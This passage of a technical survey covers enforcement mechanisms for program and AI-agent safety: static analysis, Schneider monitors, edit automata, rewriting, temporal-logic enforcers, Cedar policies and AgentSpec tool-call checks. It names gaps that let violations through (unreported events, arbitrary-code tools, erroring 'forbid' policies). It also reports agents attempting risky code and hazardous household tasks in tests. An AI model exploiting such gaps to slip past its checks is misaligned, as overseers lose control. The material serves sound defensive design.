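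*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the idea in a few lines of code. For any checker A that always finishes, there is a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A outputs "stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops. An accurate A can't output "stops", because the program would then loop forever. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in two lines, but A can never give that answer. The title sounds more alarming than the theorem is, because this version calls a system "safe" if it never makes a false claim, even if it opens the valve. The later version calls this "accurate".

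By the theorem, every system has some program it can't judge. The program is different for each system, whereas a single plan lets an environment defeat every attempt to meet an unrealizable specification. A new version of A could recognise the program that defeated the old one, but another program could then be built around the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They prove similar results for checking whether a program enters a harmful state, and for checkers that give approximate probabilities.

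Their result also holds against the objection that real computers have finite memory. For any time limit T, they construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, however large T is, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

People have an advantage over A in these proofs only because they assume that A is accurate, and if it isn't, their conclusion may be false. A could also report "if A is accurate, the program stops". The same trap works on a person, using a program that loops forever if Alice says it stops and stops otherwise. Alice can't correctly say that it stops, but anyone else who trusts her to be accurate can.

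## Choosing between static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

No tool can decide for every program whether it will ever send a message after reading a file, but the owner of a machine can still prevent a downloaded program from doing so. With static analysis, the owner checks the program before running it and rejects it unless it passes. A monitor watches the program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden send. Program rewriting changes the code beforehand so that the program can't break the rule.

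A monitor or rewriter is sound if everything that happens under it obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the policy unchanged. As with checkers, soundness alone is easy to achieve. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls enforcement "conservative" when it must be sound but need not be transparent, and notes that a monitor can enforce any property this way, though often not usefully.

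### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider studied monitors that halt a program when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system file access controls are examples. Such a monitor can base its decision on the program's past steps and its next one, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with other input. Schneider derived three conditions that every policy enforced this way must meet. In these conditions, P(σ) means that the policy accepts the trace σ.

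- The policy judges each trace by itself, so a program satisfies it when P(σ) holds for every trace σ of the program.
- If P(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some number i.

A monitor observes only one run, so it can't enforce a policy that compares traces, such as "the messages reveal nothing about the files". The condition on continuations is needed because a program may stop at any moment. Suppose a policy rejects the trace *open* but accepts *open, close*. If the monitor lets the program open a file and the program then crashes, the finished trace is *open*, which the policy rejects. The last condition holds because a monitor that never intervenes during a run has accepted that run.

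Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce any other kind of policy. Schneider did not claim that such a monitor can enforce every safety property, because there are some it cannot enforce.

His automaton for the file-and-message rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows every action, and a read moves it to "file read", where it allows every action except a send. On the trace *send, read, compute, send* it behaves as follows.

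| Next action | Current state | Response | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | no file read | allow | no file read |
| read | no file read | allow | file read |
| compute | file read | allow | file read |
| send | file read | halt the program | |

The actual trace is *send, read, compute*, which obeys the rule. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the program runs. Other safety properties need more. For example, if a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, the monitor has to store a sum that can grow without limit. Schneider saw no reason to expect that policies people care about would need much memory.

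In another of his examples, from electronic commerce, the seller's program must do nothing after a customer pays except serve that customer. If Ann pays and the program then starts on Bob's order, the monitor halts the program, which can then no longer serve Ann. A program that takes her payment and stops doesn't break the rule. Ann would prefer a rule that service eventually follows every payment, but that is a liveness property, and a monitor can't enforce it because monitors can't make the service happen.

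### What the monitor depends on

The guarantee holds only if the program can't tamper with the monitor and the monitor detects every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the definition of "send" has to cover them all. A program that looks up a web address, for example, can hide data in the address.

How much monitoring slows a program depends mostly on how often the monitor has to act. A monitor that must check every change in the program's state has to step in at every machine instruction, which could be very slow. Enforcing a rule about files adds much less delay, since the operating system already takes control whenever a program asks for a file, and one more check takes little time. Memory protection also adds little delay, because the hardware interrupts the program only when an access falls outside the permitted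 range.

### Halting within 100 steps, and the boot sector

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared monitoring with static analysis and rewriting. They say static analysis enforces a policy if it always finishes, accepts every program that satisfies the policy and rejects all others. By this definition, static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies.

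Both static analysis and monitoring can enforce the policy "the program halts within 100 steps". An analyser can check it by running the program for 100 steps on every possible sequence of 100 input symbols. Even with only two symbols, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 such sequences, so a policy can be enforceable in principle even when checking it this way would take too long in practice. A monitor only needs to count steps and halt the program at the hundredth, which satisfies the policy.

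Static analysis can also guarantee an undecidable policy by enforcing a stricter, decidable one. For example, an analyser could ensure that programs eventually halt by accepting only those that halt within 100 steps, but it would reject a good program that needs 101.

The boot sector of a disk holds the code that a computer runs when it starts, and a program that overwrites it can do a lot of damage. Hamlen and his co-authors represent the boot sector as cells 0 to 511 of a program's storage, and their policy forbids the program from writing to any of them. By the same argument as for the forbidden valve, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys this policy. A monitor can still enforce the policy, because it only has to check the address of each write just before it happens and halt the program if the address is 511 or lower.

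Mahesh Viswanathan added a condition that Schneider left implicit, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether the policy accepts a given finite trace. Policies that meet this condition and Schneider's three are called co-recursively enumerable. For any such policy, a search through a program's finite runs finds a violation if there is one and otherwise continues forever. Every decidable policy is also in this class, and a monitor could enforce it by running the whole static analysis when the program loads.

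Static analysis still has practical advantages over monitoring. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before the program runs. A monitor may halt a program after days of work, and someone may then have to undo a half-finished job. An analyser that reads the source code can also use details that the compiler has removed from the version the monitor works with.

### Rewriting a program without judging it

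A program rewriter R takes any program M and, in finite time, produces a new program R(M). Hamlen and colleagues say that it enforces a policy if

- R(M) always satisfies the policy, and
- R(M) is equivalent to M whenever M already satisfies the policy.

These are soundness and transparency, applied to whole programs. Which policies rewriting can enforce depends on what "equivalent" means. If two programs were equivalent only when their text was identical, anyone could decide the policy by rewriting a program and checking whether the text had changed, so rewriting could enforce no more policies than static analysis. "Equivalent" usually means something like "produces the same output for every input".

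Rewriting can build a monitor into the program. For the file-and-message rule, the rewriter adds a variable that records whether a read has occurred, and a test of that variable before every send. Schneider describes prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and Java. The prototypes also removed tests that could never fail, such as one before a send that can only happen at the start of a run.

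Before each step, the rewritten program that protects the boot sector simulates that step for every possible next input symbol, and stops if any of them would lead to a forbidden write. It may therefore stop a run that would have been harmless. This doesn't violate the equivalence condition, because the condition applies only to programs that never write to the boot sector, and a harmless run is stopped only if the program could write there on some other input.

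A rewriter can also change what a program does, which lets it enforce some policies that a monitor can't. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. Untrusted programs may ask for a list of the directory's contents, and the policy is that each program must behave exactly as it would if the secret file weren't there.

No monitor can enforce a requirement that a program behave the same whether or not a particular file is present. A violation is a difference between two behaviours, and it may never show in any finite run. For example, the program might stop if the file is absent and loop forever if it is present. Running a second copy that receives a list without the file doesn't solve the problem, because one copy may take much longer than the other to reach the same action, and the monitor can't tell whether that action is still coming.

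The rewriter changes the program so that every request for the list returns a version without the secret file. This doesn't affect programs that would have ignored the file, and it prevents the others from reacting to it, so the rewriter never has to determine which kind it was given. The method works only if the list is the program's only source of information about the file. A program that could also check how full the disk is might still detect the file.

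Rewriting has limits too. No rewriter can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input", if programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs. Suppose a rewriter R could. For any program M, let M′ be the program that takes a number i and an input x, simulates M on x for i steps, halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. R(M′) must halt on some input, so a search will find one, say the number j and the input x. If M halts on x within j steps, then M halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, then M′ loops on j and x while R(M′) halts, so R has changed the behaviour of M′. R may do that only to a program that violates the policy, so M′ halts on no input, and neither does M. R would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given program halts on at least one input, which is impossible.

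### Detecting a violation too late

The class of co-recursively enumerable policies turned out to include some that monitors cannot enforce. A policy belongs to the class if its violations can be detected, but to enforce it, a monitor must also be able to respond in time and in a permitted way.

Someone running a web server might want the policy "the program never stops". A monitor can easily detect that the program is about to stop, but if it can only respond by halting the program, it breaks the policy itself.

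In the other example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to untrusted programs and can't take it back or prevent its use. When a program announces that it has finished, the service may lend the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after making this announcement.

A monitor could apply this policy by blocking the announcement if the program might still use the resource, but that would require predicting the program's future, which no algorithm can do in general. The monitor could instead wait until the program uses the resource after its announcement. This is easy to detect, but by then a second program may be using the same resource, and the monitor can't stop either of them. Both tests reject exactly the same programs. The earlier definition counted the policy as enforceable because it required only that some test be computable,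 and the second test is, even though it comes too late.

Hamlen and colleagues propose that monitors can enforce the policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting. A rewritten program contains the monitor, so the monitor's interventions become part of the trace and must also satisfy the policy.

### Actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Basin and colleagues deal with the same weakness by separating controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system first, from actions it can only observe. Enforceability then requires a stricter form of safety, in which every violating trace has a finite beginning that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can make compliant. They prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition, it accepts the empty trace, and an algorithm can decide whether a given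 finite trace is the beginning of an accepted one.

Two example policies apply to a system with the actions *tick*, *fail*, *login*, *request* and *deliver*. Each tick marks one time unit. The monitor can only observe ticks and failures, but it can prevent the other three actions.

The login policy says that after a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units. The formal version forbids a login until there have been four ticks since the last failure. Three ticks wouldn't guarantee the delay, because the failure may come just before the first tick and the login just after the third, little more than two units later. A monitor can enforce this policy because every violation happens at a login, which the monitor can block. It keeps a countdown that goes back to 4 at every failure and drops by 1 at every tick, and it allows a login only when the countdown has reached 0. In the trace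 *fail, tick, tick, login*, the countdown is at 2 when the login comes, so the monitor blocks it.

The delivery policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of every request. Like other rules with a deadline, it is a safety property in the ordinary sense. After *request, tick, tick, tick*, the system has not yet broken the rule. If the next action is a delivery, the system has complied. If it is another tick, the system has broken the rule, and the monitor could not have prevented that, since halting the system earlier would only have prevented the delivery. The monitor could refuse every request so that no deadline ever starts. This would be sound but not transparent, because it would also block systems that always deliver on time.

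Schneider noticed that a monitor can enforce the limit if it is counted in execution steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Counting this way may make little difference to the customer who requested the limit.

Whether a policy is enforceable can thus depend entirely on which actions the monitor controls. Basin and colleagues give the example of a system that must respond to a failure by undoing its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose it performs *a* and *b*, fails, undoes *b*, and then fails again before it can undo *a*. If the monitor could prevent failures, it would prevent the second one, and the policy would be enforceable. But most failures can only be observed, and in that case the policy isn't enforceable. The monitor's position in a larger system matters too. A monitor on a file server may observe an administrator promoting someone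 to manager and be unable to prevent it, but it can still decide which files the new manager may open.

An algorithm can often check in advance whether a policy is enforceable. For policies written as finite automata or in linear temporal logic, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For temporal logic with time limits such as "within 3 units", it is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the length of the formula, partly because a short numeral like 1,000,000 can stand for a very long wait. For pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack to finite automata and can express the rule about undoing actions, the problem is undecidable.

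These are worst cases, and small policies can be easy to check by hand. For example, three ticks after a request, the automaton for the delivery rule can reach a state where one more tick breaks the rule. The monitor can't prevent a tick, so the policy isn't enforceable. When a policy in one of the decidable classes is enforceable, the method also produces a monitor for it.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

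Besides halting a program, edit automata (Ligatti et al., 2003) can suppress an action while the program continues and insert new actions.

The paper's example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The trace *take 2* breaks the rule, but *take 2, pay 2* obeys it, so this isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the customer's program has no good response to *take 2*. If it allows the action, the customer may never pay, and if it halts the program, it may stop an honest customer. An edit automaton holds the action back. If *pay 2* comes next, it releases both together. If something else comes next, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase. If customers pay first, it holds back the payment and lets them browse until they take the apples. Databases handle transactions similarly, by listing the intended changes and making them all at once when the transaction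 is complete.

If every run is finite, an edit automaton can enforce any property that accepts the empty trace and that an algorithm can check. It holds back everything until the trace so far obeys the property, and then releases it. Runs that may last forever are harder. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), show that edit automata can then enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, as long as the same two conditions hold. These are properties for which

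an infinite trace is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are allowed.

Every safety property meets this definition, and so do some liveness properties. An example is the rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the audit comes, and if it never comes, nothing happens. By contrast, the rule "every resource that the program opens, it eventually closes" doesn't meet the definition. Consider the trace

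*open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, …*

The program eventually closes every resource, so the rule allows the trace. But at least one resource is always open after the first action, so no later prefix of the trace satisfies the rule, and a monitor that waits for a prefix that satisfies it would hold everything back forever. This problem doesn't arise with only one resource, because the program has to close it before opening it again.

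The extra power comes from delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must pass on each acceptable action before the next one arrives. For a program that might do anything, such a monitor enforces only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. When *take 2* arrives, the monitor has to change something, in case the customer never pays. If the customer then pays, the monitor has interfered with a trace that obeys the rule.

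In practice, a monitor often can't delay an action. It can't pretend to have sent an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because the reply comes only if the email is really sent. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) makes a more general objection. In an interactive program, later events respond to earlier ones, so holding back an action often stalls the program. In the market, a customer who wants to see the apples before paying would wait for the monitor while the monitor waits for the payment. The paper therefore requires a monitor to deal with each event in finite time, before the next one, but lets it run extra copies of the program on other inputs so that it can enforce some policies that compare traces.

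Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, suggest asking of every action whether the monitor can block it and whether the monitor can insert it. A monitor can usually block an email but may be unable to write one on the program's behalf. It can delay a request, but it can't remove a delay that the program causes. It can neither block nor insert a clock tick. The delivery rule becomes enforceable if the monitor can make the delivery itself, for example from a reserve stock, provided that it gets a chance to act between the third and fourth ticks and that an extra delivery does no harm.

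### Choosing a mechanism

Halting a system can itself be dangerous, which limits the use of Schneider's monitors in safety-critical systems. Schneider saw no obstacle to using them there, since most of the requirements on such systems are safety properties, and logically he was right. But suppose a monitor halts the pump that must never deliver more than 10 milligrams of painkiller in any hour. Halting it at the first attempted overdose enforces the limit but leaves the patient without pain relief until somebody notices. Refusing that one dose and letting the pump carry on would be better. Software that keeps an aircraft level has no safe moment to halt, so it needs either a proof in advance or a simpler backup controller that can take over.

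It helps if the policy also covers the monitor's own actions, as Hamlen and colleagues' definition requires. For the pump, the engineer might add "the pump never stops without sounding an alarm". A monitor that can only halt the pump can then no longer enforce the policy, and the engineer learns this before anyone connects the pump to a patient.

| Policy | Available controls | Mechanism | Cost of error |
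|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | Stopping the program | Monitor with a step counter | A useful program that needs 101 steps never finishes |
| No send after a read | Blocking every way of sending | Monitor, or checks that a rewriter inserts | Some overhead, and unfinished work if the program halts; a crude static check would reject harmless programs instead |
| No write to the boot sector | Blocking every write to the disk | Monitor | Little overhead if the system already checks writes, but a halt may leave other files half-written |
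| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | Changing the program before it runs | Rewriting | A leak, if the program has another way to detect the file |
| No login for 3 time units after a failure | Blocking logins, but not failures or time | Monitor with a countdown | Legitimate users have to wait |
| Delivery within 3 time units of a request | Stopping the system, but not time | Static analysis or a proof before the system runs | The analysis may reject a system that always delivers on time |
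| Customers pay for the apples they take | Delaying and releasing both actions | Edit automaton | Slower purchases, or a standstill if the customer waits for the apples |
| At most 10 milligrams in any hour | Refusing single doses | Monitor that suppresses the dose | A patient in pain, if the monitor halts the pump or miscounts |

Engineers can also combine mechanisms. Suppose a program must close every file it opens before it exits. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this on an arbitrary program, because after *open* the program might exit without closing the file. But if a rewriter has already inserted code that closes open files before every exit, the monitor can safely let the program open files. Ligatti and colleagues give this as an example of how knowledge about a program's possible traces can let even the simplest monitor enforce properties that aren't safety properties.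 Such knowledge can also show that some of the monitor's checks will never fail, so the engineer can leave them out.

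## Enforcing rules with "unless" and "or" on running systems and AI agents

A monitor for the painkiller pump only has to refuse doses, but a company that holds personal data needs one that can also start actions, because the law may require the company to delete a record that nobody has touched for weeks. Since 2022, researchers in Zürich and Copenhagen have built three tools for enforcing such rules: EnfPoly, WhyEnf and EnfGuard. Each takes a rule, receives a report of every relevant event in a running system, and responds with commands to block some events and carry out others. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and variables to linear temporal logic, so a rule can apply to "every record r" or set a deadline such as "within 30 days".

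### Causing and suppressing events

*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) uses the example of a building with numbered doors. Its enforcer, EnfPoly, can close a door or keep it closed, but can't hold one open, and it detects knocks through a sensor. "Close" is therefore a causable event and "open" is suppressable. "Knock" is only observable, so EnfPoly can't enforce the safety property "nobody ever knocks".

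The tool uses the words that join the parts of a longer rule to work out which abilities it needs. The table follows the rules for WhyEnf in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024). A and B are single events.

| To make this true | The enforcer must be able to |
|---|---|
| A | cause A |
| not A | suppress A |
| A and B | cause both |
| A or B | cause at least one of them |
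| if A, then B | suppress A or cause B |
| A within 30 days | cause A before the time runs out |

A "not" swaps the ability that the enforcer needs, so the enforcer must be able to suppress A to make "not A" true and to cause A to make "not A" false.

A rule that amounts to an "or" can give the enforcer a choice of actions. Suppose the rule is "if the program sends a message, a supervisor gets an alert", and the enforcer can both block messages and raise alerts. Either action satisfies the rule, but blocking stops the program's work, while an alert only informs the supervisor. WhyEnf chooses one action when it checks the rule, before the run starts, and uses that action every time. An engineer who wants alerts can declare messages to be only observable, so that WhyEnf can't block them.

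One intervention can also make another necessary. Take the rule "door 1 never opens, and door 2 closes whenever door 1 doesn't open". If somebody tries to open door 1, only the first half would be violated, so EnfPoly suppresses the opening. That violates the second half, so EnfPoly checks the rule again and closes door 2. This process always ends because EnfPoly may either cause or suppress each kind of event, but not both, so it never undoes its own interventions.

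Rules with "eventually" are harder to enforce. Suppose the rule is "the agent deletes nothing unless it eventually files a report", and the enforcer can block deletions but can't file reports. When the agent tries to delete a record, there is no way to tell whether a report will follow. WhyEnf blocks the deletion unless the report comes at the same moment. This is sound but not transparent, since it also blocks deletions that the agent would have reported later. If the rule sets a limit of 30 days and the enforcer can file a basic report itself, the enforcer can allow the deletion and file the report on the last day if the agent hasn't done so.

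No algorithm can decide, for every rule in this logic, whether an enforcer with given abilities can enforce it. Hublet, Basin and Krstić proved this even for rules that depend only on the past and present. They also found a restricted form of rule that is always enforceable, and showed that every enforceable rule about the past and present has an equivalent in that form. So the tools check a rule's form, as Sistla's test for safety does, and an engineer may have to rewrite an enforceable rule before a tool will accept it.

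### When "not" has infinitely many answers

A rule with variables can require infinitely many actions. Suppose a rule requires a company to send a notice to everyone who has not consented. The log records a finite number of people who have consented. If a person's identifier can be any string of characters, infinitely many identifiers are not among those recorded, and the enforcer would have to send a notice to each of them.

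The usual remedy is to require a guard, an event that supplies the values to check. For example, the list of people whose records the system uses and who have not consented is finite, because the tool starts from the records in use and removes those with consent. WhyEnf requires a guard wherever it would otherwise act on an unlimited number of values. The values must come from the rule itself or from events that have already happened, because the enforcer can't use values it hasn't yet received.

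This restriction is less necessary for a monitor that only reports violations. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) described a monitoring method that allows "not" without a guard, because it represents infinite sets with finite automata. WhyEnf's monitoring component can also store a set such as "every value except 1, 2 and 3". But a finite description of such a set doesn't help a tool that has to carry out a separate action for each value in it.

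Calculated values can cause the same problem even with a guard. If alert number x must always trigger alert number x + 1, a single alert starts an endless series. EnfGuard allows calculations in rules but rejects this rule. It accepts calculations inside such a loop only if they can't keep producing new values.

### Consent, a court order and a 30-day deadline

Suppose a company may use a record only if its owner has consented and has not withdrawn the consent since, or if a court has ordered the use. It must also delete a record within 30 days of the owner's request. The rule needs two operators that look backwards. "p S q" (p since q) means that q was true at some moment up to now and p has been true ever since. "O p" (once p) means that p is true now or was true earlier. For every record r, the rule is

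G(use(r) → ((¬withdraw(r) S consent(r)) ∨ O order(r)))

G(request(r) → F≤30 delete(r)).

These formulas closely follow two that Hublet and colleagues enforce, but they refer to a court order where the originals refer to a more general "legal ground". The enforcer can suppress uses and cause deletions, but it can only observe the other events. Here is what the enforcer does with one record.

| Day | Event | Response |
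|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner consents | Note the consent |
| 5 | The system tries to use the record | Allow |
| 8 | The owner withdraws consent | Note the withdrawal |
| 9 | The system tries to use the record | Suppress |
| 10 | The owner requests deletion | Note the deadline, day 40 |
| 12 | A court orders the use of the record | Note the order |
| 13 | The system tries to use the record | Allow, because of the order |
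| 40 | Nothing happens | Delete the record before day 41 begins |

On day 9, the rule's consent condition is false and there is no court order yet. The enforcer can't create consent or a court order, so it has to suppress the use. On day 40 there is no event to respond to, but WhyEnf can still act because it also runs a check before every clock tick.

Working through the trace also shows a possible mistake in the rule. On day 40 the enforcer deletes a record that a court has ordered the company to use, because the deletion rule has no exception for court orders. If the company's lawyers want one, the engineer can change the second formula to

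G(request(r) → F≤30 (delete(r) ∨ O order(r))).

The order on day 12 now satisfies the rule, so the record stays. Without an order, the enforcer would still delete the record on day 40, because deletion is the only side of the "or" it can bring about. "Once" means a court order never expires, which the lawyers may want to change too.

Hublet and colleagues tried WhyEnf on seven rules that an earlier study had drawn from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It could enforce six. It couldn't enforce the rule that the system must eventually use any data it collects, because it can block a use but can't make one happen. One of the six requires the system to eventually delete the data it collects, but sets no deadline. WhyEnf can enforce that rule only after somebody chooses a deadline, which makes the rule stricter.

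### Speed

An enforcer must respond before the system's clock moves on, and that time includes both its calculations and its communication with the system. To test WhyEnf, Hublet and colleagues replayed a log of 5,630 events that a real system recorded over 515 days. At 400,000 times the original speed, or about 51 events per second, the longest delay for any of the six rules was 96 milliseconds. The tool handled about 600 events per second for the two deletion rules, which don't refer to past events and so don't require it to keep a history.

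EnfGuard is often faster. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 39 rules from six collections, and it kept up with the original speed of the logs on all but one. For the largest GDPR rule, it handled 810 events per second, compared with 25 for WhyEnf. It handled roughly 20 to 200 events per second on rules that involve frequent counting or statistics, and 14,000 on some simple rules. These figures come from replayed logs, so they don't include the delays a live system would add.

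In the same tests, WhyEnf gave wrong results on two rules for a Nokia data-collection project, although Hublet and colleagues had proved its algorithm sound. The proof covers only the algorithm, and the program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

### "Permit" and "forbid" in Cedar

Many rules need no memory of earlier events. They say who may do what to which data, and a simpler kind of tool can enforce them. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a language for such rules. An application sends Cedar a request, for example that Aaron wants to create a task list, and Cedar replies "allow" or "deny". Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how it decides. Each policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", and Cedar allows a request if

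at least one "permit" applies and no "forbid" applies.

A request that no policy mentions is denied, and a "forbid" overrides every "permit". The order of the policies makes no difference. If one policy lets all users create lists and another forbids interns from creating them, an intern can't create a list.

The position of an "unless" matters, though. Suppose an AI agent may delete a record only after somebody has approved the deletion. One could write a "permit" that applies when there is an approval. This works until somebody adds another "permit", perhaps one that lets administrators do anything, and then runs the agent with an administrator's rights. A "forbid" with an exception is safer:

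forbid(principal, action == Action::"DeleteRecord", resource) unless { context.approved };

No later "permit" can override this. But the exception doesn't grant permission by itself, so the agent also needs a "permit" that covers deletions.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation. If that policy is a "permit", the user may lose access, but if it is a "forbid", the ban no longer applies to that request. In the example, this could happen if the application left the deletion's approval status out of the request. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by checking policies against a description of the data that each request must contain.

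Cedar's designers left some features out of the language so that a tool can answer questions about every possible request, such as whether two sets of policies always allow the same requests. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer removes the ban on interns creating lists and instead adds an exception for interns to the "permit" policy. The change also stops interns from seeing lists they own, which the original "permit" allowed, though the two versions look equivalent. The analysis finds a request that the old version allows and the new one denies.

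To do this, Cedar translates the policies into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The formula has to include the condition that groups can't contain each other in a circle. Imposing this condition on all possible groups would make the problem undecidable, and the solver might time out or return "unknown". But a policy can refer to only a finite number of groups, so imposing the condition on those is enough, and the answers are then exact. In tests on three example applications, the translation and search took 75 milliseconds on average.

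Cedar evaluates each request using only the data that comes with it. To enforce "no send after a read", the application has to record that a read occurred and include that fact in every later send request. Cedar's guarantees don't cover this record-keeping.

### Checks between an AI agent and its tools

When an AI agent uses a tool, its language model writes a proposed call, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob", and ordinary software carries it out. A check placed between the two can block any call that passes through it, so those calls are suppressable events. The check doesn't have to predict what the model will propose.

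*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a set of conditions, and a response that runs if all the conditions hold. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have a language model reconsider the step. Only some of these responses provide a guarantee. Stopping the agent prevents the transfer, but the result of reconsidering depends on the model.

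An exception that contains an "or" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the software should ask the user about a transfer unless the recipient is family or the amount is below 10 dollars. This needs one rule with two conditions, that the recipient is not family and that the amount is not below 10 dollars. With a separate rule for each condition, the software would ask about a large transfer to a son, even though the exception covers family. Giving each half of an "or" its own monitor is the same mistake.

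Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. In the first test, a code-writing agent received 750 risky requests in 25 categories and tried to run code for 422 of them. In 58 of those cases, the code didn't contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91 percent. Most of the misses were side-channel flaws, where a program reveals information indirectly. Reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

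The test of a household robot covered ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and breakage. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 15 and 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in nine of the categories. With them, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In the third test, a self-driving system that had previously broken the law in eight scenarios obeyed it in all eight.

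Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the code-writing agent took about 25 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that such rules can stop known dangers, but are much weaker evidence about dangers nobody has described.

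### Rules that a language model translates from English

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write them. For the first two agents, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations.

The result for the household robot is unclear because the paper gives 95.56 percent both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as their precision, which normally means the share of alarms that were justified. It also gives a recall of 70.96 percent. If recall has its usual meaning, the share of risky cases caught, the rules missed nearly three in ten. Much stronger models than o1 have come out since, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of mistake.

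Some of the generated rules were too weak. A rule about misplacing lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Some rules for code protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones.

Others were too strict. Given the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The handwritten rule stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. Part of the problem is that the instruction doesn't specify which results are unsafe. For traffic, the model's rule brought the car to a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

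A person who reads a generated rule may quickly notice a blanket ban, because the agent starts failing at ordinary tasks. A missing condition causes no trouble until the dangerous case arises, so the tests must include cases that the rule should block, as they must for other specifications.

### Which actions a rule covers

As Schneider warned, a rule about sending applies only to the actions that its definition of "send" includes. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), whether a rule is enforceable therefore depends on which events rules can refer to and which of those events the enforcer is assumed to be able to cause or suppress.

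Developers have to connect that vocabulary to the real system. Hublet, Basin and colleagues point out in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025) that rules refer to abstract events, while systems carry out concrete actions. Developers must make the system report the right event for each action and ensure that the enforcer's commands have the intended effect. In the data example, the command on day 40 satisfies the formula, but if a copy of the record survives in a backup, the company still hasn't done what the owner asked.

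Some gaps in the reporting are more dangerous than others. If the enforcer never hears of the owner's consent, it blocks a lawful use, and somebody will probably complain. If it never hears of the withdrawal, it allows an unlawful use and nobody may notice. Pushing the negations inwards shows which events need the most care. The first formula becomes

G(¬use(r) ∨ (¬withdraw(r) S consent(r)) ∨ O order(r)).

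The enforcer can miss a violation if it gets no report of an event that has a "not" in front of it in the rule, here a use or a withdrawal. Missing reports of other events, such as the approvals absent from the AgentDojo recordings, can only make the enforcer too strict.

The difficulty of enforcing a rule on an AI agent depends largely on the agent's tools. A tool that does one thing, such as refunding an order, is easy to classify. A tool that runs any code the agent writes can have almost any effect, and no checker can always tell from the code what the effect will be. Wang and colleagues use rules for code that match particular features of the program text, but they acknowledge that analysing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. An engineer can often avoid the problem by placing the check at a point that every route to the effect must pass through. For example, if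 the database itself blocks unapproved deletions, the rule holds however the agent's code is written.

The default for actions that no rule covers also matters. AgentSpec allows them, including actions that nobody thought of. Cedar denies any request that no "permit" covers, so if nobody thought of an action the agent needs, the agent can't finish its task. But Cedar can deny only the requests it receives, so the application still has to send it every tool call.

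## Proving the property for one program

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an engineer usually needs to verify only one, and people can often prove that one safe. Every method of doing so has some limitation. It may reject safe programs, cover only short runs, or leave the hardest part of the argument to a person or, more recently, an AI model.

### Admitting only programs that the checker can follow

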